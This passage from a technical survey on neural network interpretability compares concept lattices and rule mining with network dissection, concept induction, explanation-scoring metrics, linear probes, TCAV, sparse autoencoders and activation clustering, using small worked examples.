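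The output is also short enough to read. ExplaiNN found at most about 3,000 rules for any pair of layers, which would take 50 hours to read at a minute per rule. But a pattern missing from the output may still be in the table.

### Making a lattice smaller

The simplest way to shrink a lattice is to set a minimum support, as in mining closed itemsets. Researchers call the part that remains an iceberg lattice. Setting a minimum support saves computing and reading time, but it discards rare concepts. In a collection of 100,000 photographs with 100 for each of 1,000 classes, a minimum support of 1 per cent would remove every concept confined to a single class.

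Another approach is to rank concepts by stability, a measure Kuznetsov proposed. The stability of a concept is the share of subsets of its extent that have exactly the same active units in common as the whole extent. Suppose ten inputs share three units, and nine of the ten also activate a fourth. Half of all subsets leave out the tenth input, and every input in those subsets also activates the fourth unit, so the concept's stability is at most 50 per cent. If only five of the ten activated the fourth unit, it could be as high as 97 per cent. A low score is therefore a warning that the concept may exist only because one activation fell just short of the threshold. But a concept with a single input can never score above 50 per cent, even if it is real. This would count against the individual monkey faces at the bottom of the lattice from the brain recordings.

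Hirth and Hanika suggest looking only at the irreducible concepts, which are not overlaps of other concepts. There are never more of these than there are columns, so a network with 16 units has at most 32, even when each unit has a second column for inactivity. All the other concepts can be worked out from them. However, the extent of an irreducible concept is always the set of inputs with a cross in one particular column. The analyst therefore has to interpret units one at a time and loses the combinations that the lattice was built to show.

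Dürrschnabel and colleagues remove attributes (columns) instead. They choose which attributes to keep by measuring how much each one adds to the number of contranominal scales. Every implication among the remaining attributes stays valid and no false ones appear, but distinctions that depended only on the removed attributes are lost.

An analyst can also skip the lattice and compute only the implications. Testing one implication takes a single closure computation, but a complete list may be no shorter than the lattice because even the canonical basis can grow exponentially.

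An input with eight active units can belong to at most 2⁸ = 256 concepts. This limit is why sparse activity helps and why Hirth and Hanika's close-up of four fruits works. The close-up shows only how the chosen fruits are related, so the analyst has to know in advance which fruits to examine.

### The size of language models

Language models are much wider than the fruit networks. Qwen3-32B, the open model in Cammarata's audit, has 25,600 units in each of its 64 main hidden layers, or about 1.6 million in total. ExplaiNN's worst-case running time per input would be more than 9,000 times as long for two such layers as for two layers of 4,096 units. Qwen3-32B's units are also almost never exactly zero, so an analyst would have to choose a threshold that makes the table sparse. The companies behind the strongest models don't publish the models' widths.

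Tables built from sparse autoencoders have even more columns but far fewer crosses per row. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 sparse autoencoders, with up to about 65,000 features each, on 168,964 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. In one of the largest, about 40 features are active on each token, which gives about 6.8 million crosses in total. Both figures fall between those for the TV Tropes and DBLP tables, so listing all the concepts might take seconds or days, depending on how much the tokens' active features overlap.

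Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by computing closures on demand, one human concept at a time. The time needed to compute a closure depends on the size of the table, not the size of the lattice. With one bit per cell, a table of 168,964 tokens and 65,000 features takes up about 1.4 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer can find a closure in seconds by going through the table at most twice. But the analyst has to supply the starting concept, so this approach misses groupings that nobody thinks to ask about.

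## How do dissection methods name a single unit, and how does mining compare?

Dissection methods take one unit, search a long list of human concepts for the best match, and give the unit that name with a score for how well it fits. Lattices and rules leave the naming to the analyst. Computing a closure on demand starts with one human concept and finds the units that go with it.

### Network dissection

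The first of these methods comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It needs images in which people have already marked what is where. Bau and colleagues merged several such collections, so that a single pixel can have the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. Labels for textures and scenes apply to whole images. The method compares every unit of a convolutional layer with 1,197 labels:

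1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Set the unit's threshold so that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed it.
3. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each label, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both.
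5. Give the unit the label with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union, which is another name for the Jaccard index that Mihelčić and colleagues used to match descriptions. It also works on the table of four images if we count whole images instead of pixels:

| Label | Images with the label | Overlap with n1 | Overlap with n2 |
|---|---|---|---|
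| face | monkey face, human face | 1 | 1/3 |
| monkey | monkey face, monkey hand | 1/3 | 1 |
| hand | monkey hand | 0 | 1/2 |
| primate | all but the spider | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Unit n1 is active on exactly the two faces, so it overlaps "face" completely. It shares one image with "monkey", out of three in either group. Dissection would therefore name n1 "face" and n2 "monkey". If the concept list lacked both labels, dissection would name both units "primate". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit gets a poor score if the concept it matches is not on the list.

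A cut-off of 0.04 is low but well above chance. If a label covers as many pixels as the unit's active region, about 8 per cent of that region has to fall on the label, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. A coarse grid also can't follow the outline of a lamp closely, which limits the overlap a unit can reach. The fixed size of the active region lowers the scores of common labels. If "sky" covered 20 per cent of all pixels, a unit active only on sky could score at most 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025 and would fail. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of matches but not the ranking of the networks.

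They also asked paid workers whether the labels described the image regions that activated each unit most. For the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of a scene network, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent, because the list has few words for simple patterns. For example, the method gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that people described as "horizontal lines".

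With more than a thousand labels to choose from, some matches could be accidental. Bau and colleagues' test of Szegedy and colleagues' claim that single units have no special status also addresses this concern. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random combinations of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The later layers could undo the mixing, so the network's answers need not change. The same search matched the combinations to 80 per cent fewer distinct labels than the original units. The long list of labels therefore does not explain most of the original matches, and the network's accuracy does not guarantee that this layer's units can be named.

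### Formulas instead of single labels

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended the search to combinations of labels joined by AND, OR and NOT. Suppose the only labels for the four images were "face", "hand" and "human". The best single label for n2 would be "hand", with an overlap of 1/2. The formula "hand OR (face AND NOT human)" picks out exactly the two monkey pictures, so its overlap is 1.

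There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses a beam search. It repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas with one more label and keeps the ten best results. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this search can miss the best formula.

For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels, a gain of 68 per cent. Some gain was certain, because the search for longer formulas also includes single labels, and long formulas can fit chance patterns in the images. For some units, the longer formula is clearly better. Unit 106 matched "bullring" with an overlap of 0.05, while its ten-label formula, which includes baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excludes football fields, has an overlap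 of 0.17.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged 31 per cent of them polysemantic. The other 88 included 28 whose formulas listed seemingly unrelated words, although their images had something in common. One unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responded to vertical rails, for which there was no label. Someone who read only the formula would have called this unit polysemantic. Similarly, the unit described as "cats and cars" may have responded to a V shape.

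They also measured how accurate the network was on the inputs that activated each unit. In the scene classifier, accuracy was higher for units with better-fitting formulas, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation was −0.60 in a language network that classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The labels used to describe that network's units were mostly words and parts of speech. Several units were active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, a pattern the network associated with contradiction. A unit that a few words can describe this well has probably learned a shortcut, since the task requires more than spotting words. A good score for a name therefore does not show that the network is reasoning well.

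Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to change the networks' answers in predictable ways. They chose units with large weights to a class, then edited the inputs by adding words or image patches that fitted those units' formulas. The changed answers are better evidence than any overlap score that the networks use these units, although an inserted patch also affects other units.

These formulas describe only a unit's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each, much like giving a unit several columns in a formal context. A more practical limitation is the need for outlined images, which *CoSy* (2024) notes along with the method's focus on convolutional units. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron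 Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of people to draw the outlines.

### Concept induction

Concept induction needs to know only which objects are in an image, not where they are. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) combined it with the hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia classes mentioned earlier. The names come from a reasoner for description logic, a formal language for defining classes such as "images that contain a road and a car".

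In the main experiment, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,370 photographs through a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, and studied the 64 units of its last hidden layer one at a time. A unit's positive examples were the photographs that produced at least 80 per cent of its highest activation, and its negative examples were those that produced at most 20 per cent. They did not use the rest. Unit 1's highest activation was 10.90, so its limits were 8.72 and 2.18. The reasoner then searched for a class that includes the positive examples and excludes the negative ones, and for unit 1 it returned "cross walk". It used shortcuts from an algorithm in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018) to search such a large hierarchy in reasonable time.

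The reasoner ranks classes by coverage, the share of positive and negative examples that the class sorts correctly. Coverage was above 0.96 for every unit that was ever active, but high coverage is weak evidence for a label if negative examples greatly outnumber positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a class that applies to none of the images has a coverage of 0.99. Unit 60 received the label "paper towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new images found with those words activated it.

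Dalal and colleagues therefore treat each label as a hypothesis and test it on new images from Google. They count a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the images found with it activate the unit. Of 186 crosswalk images, 165 (88.7 per cent) activated unit 1, compared with 28.9 per cent of the images found with other units' labels. They used another 47 crosswalk images in a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all images by the unit's activation and checks whether those with the label rank higher than chance would explain.

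In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) state that an image activates a unit if it reaches 80 per cent of the unit's highest activation, but their published numbers do not fit this. The 47 crosswalk images had an average activation of 4.17, which would be impossible if 91 per cent of them had reached the threshold of 8.72. For many units, they also give the same percentages in a table of activations above zero. It seems that any activation above zero was enough, which is a much easier standard to meet.

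Concept induction confirmed labels for 20 of the 64 units, 14 of which were never active on the original photographs. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed the Mann–Whitney test. However, a unit's label can pass the test without the unit being a detector. Unit 43, labelled "central reservation", was active on 97.5 per cent of the images with that label and 85.4 per cent of the others. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), which used a different network and set of photographs, reports 32 confirmed labels for 64 units, and 29 of those labels passed the test.

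### Against CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

The 2026 paper also compares concept induction with two methods that choose labels using large models. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each photograph. It then picks the word whose fit most closely follows the unit's activations across the photographs. The other gives GPT-4 the names of the objects in the positive and negative examples and asks what distinguishes the positive examples.

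| Method | Labels confirmed | Passed the test | Different labels among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

GPT-4 named the most units, and one of its two failures may be a misprint, since a z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, not the printed 0.164. But Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction because it produced more varied labels and its reasoning can be checked step by step. Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "bathroom", "bedroom" and "living room", repeat the classes that the network was trained to recognise, so they reveal little about how it recognises them. A label such as "shower stall, cistern" is more informative. In a separate study, however, human judges found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than those from concept induction, and preferred labels written by people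 to both.

Object names are of little use for the earlier layers of a network. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) replaced them with measured properties such as texture and edge direction. They studied four networks that classify photographs of crops and weeds, using small patches that show mostly background. Of 48,013 pairs of a unit and a property, 27.4 per cent still held on new images. This share averaged 40.2 per cent in the middle layers and 12.0 per cent in the deep ones. The result fits Bau and colleagues' finding that colours and textures dominate the early layers and objects the late ones, so which layer seems easiest to interpret depends on the vocabulary.

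### Which scores can be trusted?

Language models can also describe units in free text, without a fixed list of concepts, as GPT-4 did in OpenAI's 2023 project. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for polysemantic units in language models, scores its descriptions by the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out text. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that many such methods look only at a unit's strongest activations and assume that the unit has a clear function.

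Researchers have used very different scores to decide whether a description is good. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 of them, beginning with an invented unit that is active only on pets. The images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Two of the scores are the confidences of association rules between the unit and the label:

| Label | Confidence of unit → label | Confidence of label → unit | Overlap |
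|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first confidence, which people measure when they check whether a unit's top images fit a name, doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too general. The second, which concept induction uses to confirm labels, doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too specific. Only the overlap is highest for "pet" alone. Lift is 2 for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so a rule miner would also need support, which is higher for "pet" than for the other two.

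Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. They took a label that fitted a unit and either removed it from a random half of the inputs that had it, or added it to random inputs until it was twice as common. A good score should fall in both cases. They required a noticeable drop for more than 90 per cent of units, both in real networks and in simulations. Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the closely related F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when half of the sample consisted of a unit's strongest activations, a shortcut that OpenAI's project had used.

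Most failures came from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on all 1,000 pets in 100,000 images and on nothing else, and half of the pets are dogs. Changing the label from "pet" to "dog" cuts the overlap from 1 to 0.5. Another score, inverse AUC, compares each image that has the label with each image that doesn't, and measures how often the one with the label activates the unit more, counting ties as half. It only drops from 1 to 0.997, because the unit is still inactive on nearly all the images without the label.

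Inverse AUC is the Mann–Whitney statistic divided by the number of pairs, so concept induction's statistical test has the same weakness. It can show that a label is related to a unit, but it can hardly show whether the label is too narrow. Dalal and colleagues' study of crops and weeds also reports an effect size, Cliff's delta, but this is the same quantity rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known meanings, such as those in the output layer, and checked which scores ranked the right label above the wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of a perfect 1, and overlap scored 0.81. They think overlap did worse because it requires a threshold, which discards information and is hard to set well for every unit.

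### Beating the luckiest match

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, avoid the threshold and also account for the number of labels they try. Their tool gives each pair of a unit and a concept two scores. Saliency is the mutual information between the unit's activation and the presence of the concept, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Selectivity is the concept's share of the unit's total saliency:

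selectivity = saliency for this concept / sum of saliencies for all concepts

If a unit has a saliency of 0.2 for one concept and 0.1 for each of two others, its selectivity for the first is 0.5. Dropping one of the other concepts from the test raises that selectivity to 0.67. Selectivity is therefore comparable only between units tested with the same concepts.

To rule out chance, Knauer and colleagues shuffle the concept labels among the inputs, keeping each input's labels together. They repeat the whole search after each shuffle and count a real match only if it beats nearly all of the best matches from the shuffled data. The rules linking units to the colours and shapes of fruits lacked this kind of check.

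They tried the tool on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using hospital emergency records and several hundred diagnosis codes as concepts. Fewer than 1 per cent of the units were significantly salient and selective for a diagnosis. One first-layer unit that passed responded to disorders of fluid and salt balance but much less to dehydration. The test covers one unit at a time and would miss a diagnosis that only a combination of units identifies, so the low figure does not mean that the network does not use diagnoses.

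### Joining labels or joining units

Dissection explains a single unit by combining labels. In the table of four images, a dissection method with a small vocabulary describes n2 as "hand OR (face AND NOT human)". Mining instead combines units to isolate a set of inputs, such as n1 and n2, which together pick out the monkey face.

| | Dissection and concept induction | Concept lattices and association rules |
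|---|---|---|
| Labels | needed for the search | needed only to name the results, or for rules about classes |
| Units described at a time | usually one | any number |
| Effect of a missed activation | slightly lower score | a concept may vanish from the lattice, or a rule may lose some confidence |
| Pattern without a name | missed, or described clumsily | found, but left unnamed |
| Usual test | overlap with labels, or new images | counts, compression, or removing the units |

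Dissection tolerates noise better than a lattice. If n1 narrowly misses its threshold on the human face, the lattice loses the concept "face", as described earlier. In dissection, the overlap of n1 with "face" only falls from 1 to 1/2, which leaves "face" tied with "monkey" as the best label. With 100 faces instead of two, one missed activation would lower the overlap only to 0.99 but could still remove the concept from the lattice.

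Another advantage of dissection is that its pixel labels show where in the image a unit is active. Some of the patterns that Li and colleagues mined for "boat" turned out to respond to the coastline behind it. An overlap score computed on pixels would have distinguished the boat from the coastline, if both were on the list of labels.

The main weakness of dissection is that it looks for concepts in single units. Dalal and colleagues addressed this by combining units with related labels. One unit for "skyscraper" was active on 99.4 per cent of skyscraper images and on 54.9 per cent of others. Requiring four such units to be active together lowered these figures to 80.6 and 13.1 per cent. As expected of an itemset, the group misses more skyscrapers but is far more specific. However, because 64 units form 2⁶⁴ possible groups, they considered only units that already had similar names. They would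 never have combined a unit for "face" with a unit for "monkey", whereas mining compares the units' activity and ignores their names.

Dissection could also be used to name the concepts that mining finds. The extent of a formal concept is a set of inputs, like the set that activates a single unit, so the same overlap score applies. Together, n1 and n2 match "monkey face" with an overlap of 1, while each alone scores 1/2. But matching the 134,100 concepts of the largest 16-unit fruit lattice with 1,197 labels would require testing about 160 million pairs. Many would match by chance, so the analyst would need to repeat the whole search on shuffled labels to check for this, as Knauer and colleagues did.

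## What do probes and directions find that sets of active units miss?

A set of units picks out the inputs that activate all of them. Every unit in the set counts equally, and it makes no difference how strongly each one is active. Probes drop both restrictions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a human concept from a layer's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, gives each unit a weight w, adds up the weighted activations a and a constant b, and answers "yes" if

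w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b > 0

To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without the concept and adjusts the probe's weights until it makes few mistakes. If each input is a point with one coordinate per unit, the probe is a flat boundary between two groups of points. Its weights form an arrow at right angles to that boundary, and researchers call this arrow a direction. In the experiments in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), flat boundaries separated the classes better at each deeper layer, although the network was trained to make the classes separable this way only at the last layer.

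### When only relative strength matters

Suppose two units are active on every input, and an input belongs to the concept if u1 is more active than u2:

| | u1 | u2 | Concept | u1 − u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input A | 3 | 1 | yes | 2 |
| input B | 9 | 7 | yes | 2 |
| input C | 4 | 6 | no | −2 |
| input D | 1 | 3 | no | −2 |

With a threshold of zero, every cell gets a cross, so the lattice has a single formal concept, with all four inputs and both units. Any rule about the units has a lift of 1. But a probe with weights 1 and −1 and no constant separates the inputs perfectly.

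Extra thresholds help only a little, as they did with the units that cancelled each other out. C passes any combination of thresholds that A and B both pass, because its values lie between theirs (4 is between 3 and 9, and 6 is between 1 and 7).

### When exactly one of two units is active

Now suppose an input belongs to the concept if exactly one of the units is active:

| | u1 | u2 | Concept |
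|---|---|---|---|
| input E | 1 | 0 | yes |
| input F | 0 | 1 | yes |
| input G | 1 | 1 | no |
| input H | 0 | 0 | no |

No linear probe can get all four right. E requires w₁ + b > 0 and F requires w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. G requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 and H requires b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These two sums can't both hold, so a linear probe can get at most three right.

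Two rules with negated units express the concept exactly:

- u1 active, u2 inactive → concept
- u1 inactive, u2 active → concept

Each rule has a confidence of 1 and a lift of 2. A miner can find these rules only with the second set of columns, which records inactivity. Even then, inputs E and F share no cross, so the lattice splits the concept into two formal concepts with one input each.

The failure on these two units need not extend to the whole layer. If the layer had a third unit that was active only when u1 and u2 both were, a linear probe could succeed by subtracting it twice. A set of active units can also succeed if the units are the right ones. Zhang and colleagues prove when suitable ReLU units exist. For a finite collection of inputs, one unit can separate the concept if the smallest convex region around the concept's points does not touch the smallest convex region around the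 other points. Several units that must be active together can separate it if no other point falls within the concept's region. Here the line from E to F crosses the line from G to H, so one unit is not enough. But neither G nor H lies on the line from E to F, so two units are enough, one active when u1 + u2 is above 0.5 and the other when it is below 1.5. The proof does not show that training will produce such units.

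### Does the output respond to the direction?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used directions to test whether a concept matters to a network's answer, for example whether stripes matter to "zebra". They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures. The classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v. They then calculated how fast the class's score h rises when the activations a of a zebra photograph move a tiny distance ε along v:

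S = [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε, as ε shrinks to zero

Suppose the zebra score rises by 2 for each unit of activation added to u1 and falls by 1 for each unit added to u2, and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations towards stripes raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore typically trained each concept's direction 500 times against different random pictures, and kept the concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted" as a spurious influence on the class "zebra". Thirty pictures per concept were enough to find that arms matter to the class "dumbbell".

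They also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of them wrong, and then removed the captions to see which networks could still classify the pictures. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who were instead shown heat maps of the important pixels correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

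The score counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises the class score of every zebra image only slightly still gets the maximum score of 1. In the last hidden layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so S is the same for every image and a single vector can only score 0 or 1.

### One filter against many

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the labelled images from network dissection to measure how much a combination of units improves on the best single unit. They tested the image classifier AlexNet on two tasks for each concept, marking the pixels that show the concept and deciding whether an image contains it. For each task, they compared the best single filter with a learned weighting of all the filters in a layer. The table gives the share of concepts for which the weighting did at least as well as the single filter on new images.

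| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classifying images | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

For some concepts the gain was large, up to a factor of four even for simple colours. A weighting can always match the best filter by giving the others a weight of zero, so training had gone wrong for any concept where the weighting did worse than the best filter. Most of those concepts had very few example images or were tiny objects.

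The number of filters needed depended on the concept and the task. In the fifth layer, marking a concept's pixels worked best with about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification mostly stopped improving at around 50 filters, though scenes needed only about 15. Many filters were also useful for several concepts. One that responded to the torsos of farm animals was among the best for "sheep", "horse" and "cow".

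For marking pixels, Fong and Vedaldi applied their weights to crosses, which record only whether each filter was above its threshold at a position. The gain on this task must therefore come from how the crosses are combined, not from how strongly the filters were active. A position counts as part of the concept if the weights of the filters active there add up to more than zero. With weights of 2, 1 and −4, either of the first two filters is enough unless the third is active too. An itemset matches only when all its units are active. ExplaiNN's "at least some of these" rules come closer to this weighted sum, but they still give every unit the same weight.

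### Three features in two units

Superposition, the leading explanation for polysemantic units, means that a layer represents more features than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units, u1 and u2, has to represent cats, cars and spiders. It could represent a cat as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and a spider as (0.7, 0.7). Each unit is then polysemantic, since u1 is active on cats and spiders and u2 on cars and spiders. This works as long as the features rarely occur together, because a faint cat next to a faint car, at 0.7 each, would produce the same activations as a spider.

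Thousands of units allow a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so the features interfere less, though each unit still contributes to many of them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, treat polysemantic units as a consequence of superposition. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the later survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that superposition remains unproven in large language models, and that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units for all its features.

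### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a few active features in two steps. First, an encoder computes the feature activations z from the layer's activations x, usually with weighted sums and ReLU. Then a decoder, which has a direction for each feature, rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active features. In the standard version, training minimises

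|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_d)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets how heavily active features count against the result.

In the example, the autoencoder can rebuild the spider's (0.7, 0.7) exactly with either the spider feature at 1 or the cat and car features at 0.7 each. The second term, the penalty, is 1 with the spider feature and 1.4 with the other two, so training favours the spider feature. The decoder's directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening the directions to match. The preference for few features can also select the wrong ones. Rebuilding a clear cat beside a clear car, (1, 1), gives a penalty of 2 with the cat and car features but only 1.4 with the spider feature, so training favours the spider feature even though no spider is present.

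An encoder can also recover the information lost by reducing activations to crosses in the first of the two small tables. A feature that computes ReLU(u1 − u2) is active on inputs A and B and inactive on C and D, so adding it as a column puts a cross wherever u1 is more active than u2.

Some versions use a top-k rule instead of the penalty. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150. Either way, the output is the kind of table mining needs, with few crosses in each row and zero as a natural threshold. Researchers have already built concept lattices from such output.

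Autoencoder features are not fully dependable as columns. According to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a badly tuned autoencoder may never be active. A general feature can also be inactive on a word that has a more specific feature. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because "short" has its own feature. The table then lacks that cross, and the lattice no longer places "short" under "starts with S". Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, so two lattices of the same layer could differ for reasons unrelated to the network. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a form of sparse coding that is more consistent between runs and performs about as well as the strongest autoencoders when a probe is limited to one or five features.

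### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If these features matched the concepts a model works with, they should make concepts easier to detect, especially from few or faulty examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, on 113 yes-or-no tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players. For each task, a program used validation data to choose the most promising of several probing methods, once with probes on autoencoder features among the options and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, the program chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance. Including them did not help when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong either.

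Autoencoder probes also often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for instance in another language. One reason was that a probe could include features unrelated to its concept. In a probe for the phrase "living room", one of the eight features responded to equipment for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe on the changed inputs.

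*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives a more recent example from physics. A linear probe predicted how far off the model's estimate of a particle's direction would be. Given one bad estimate and one good one, it predicted a larger error for the bad one about 92.5 per cent of the time. No single autoencoder feature passed the study's tests for that task, because the information in the layer was spread over more than one feature.

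Barez and colleagues conclude that probes and other supervised methods often work better when labelled examples exist, while autoencoders remain useful for finding features that nobody thought to label. Rule mining and concept lattices share this advantage, but turning features into crosses in a table cannot add information. Mining autoencoder features is therefore easier to justify as a way to find unexpected groupings than as a better way to detect known ones.

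### Clusters of whole activation profiles

Clustering needs no labels, like mining, but still uses how strongly every unit activates, as probing does. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) groups inputs whose whole activation profiles are close together. It divides each unit's activations by their largest absolute value so that units with a wide range do not dominate. For convolutional layers, it first averages each filter's activations over all positions. Its clustering method, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of at least five inputs, does not need the number of groups in advance, and can leave outliers ungrouped.

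In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the first layer already had separate clusters for 1s that lean left, lean right or stand upright. In a late layer of an ImageNet classifier, one cluster showed people holding fish. Nearly all the training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler with the catch, so the network may have learned the angler along with the fish. Eight practitioners who named a selection of clusters mostly agreed with one another.

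Unlike a formal concept, a cluster has no intent, only an average profile. An input can belong to many formal concepts but to at most one cluster per layer. Cluster membership also depends on which other inputs are nearby, so adding photographs can split or merge clusters. An advantage of clusters is that one activation just below a threshold doesn't exclude an input, as it can from a formal concept.

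A method that keeps activation strengths can still miss a concept that depends on them. In the first small table, A and B both belong to the concept, but after Bäuerle and colleagues' scaling they are further apart than any other pair of inputs, because B activates both units far more strongly than A does. A probe finds the relevant difference because it is trained on labels that mark which inputs belong to the concept.

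### Does the network use what a probe finds?

Because a probe is trained on labels, separately from the network, it may also detect a correlation that the network never uses, an objection that Lee and colleagues summarise. A related worry is that a flexible probe might learn the concept on its own from whatever the activations contain.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined whether a probe could score well by memorising words. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

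| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

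*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unnatural and rewards pure memorising, because a word such as "love" gets the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, the same principle that ExplaiNN applies to rules. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses control tasks. It takes states from different points in a language model's written reasoning and shuffles labels only among states from the same point. All 50 of its main probes beat these controls, so the probes detected more than a state's position in the reasoning.

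None of this shows that the network uses the information. For that, experimenters remove it and watch the output. Amnesic probing subtracts from each input's activations h the part that lies along the probe's direction w:

h − (h·w / |w|²) w

In the first small table, w is (1, −1). For input A, h·w is 2 and |w|² is 2, so erasing the concept turns (3, 1) into (2, 2). Input B becomes (8, 8), C becomes (5, 5) and D becomes (2, 2). This removes the difference between the two units but keeps their overall level. If the network does worse, it probably relied on the difference, though erasing one concept can damage related ones. If nothing changes, the network may have had a second copy of the information elsewhere. The opposite experiment replaces C's part along w with the part removed from A, which turns (4, 6) into (6, 4), and tests whether the output shifts towards the concept.

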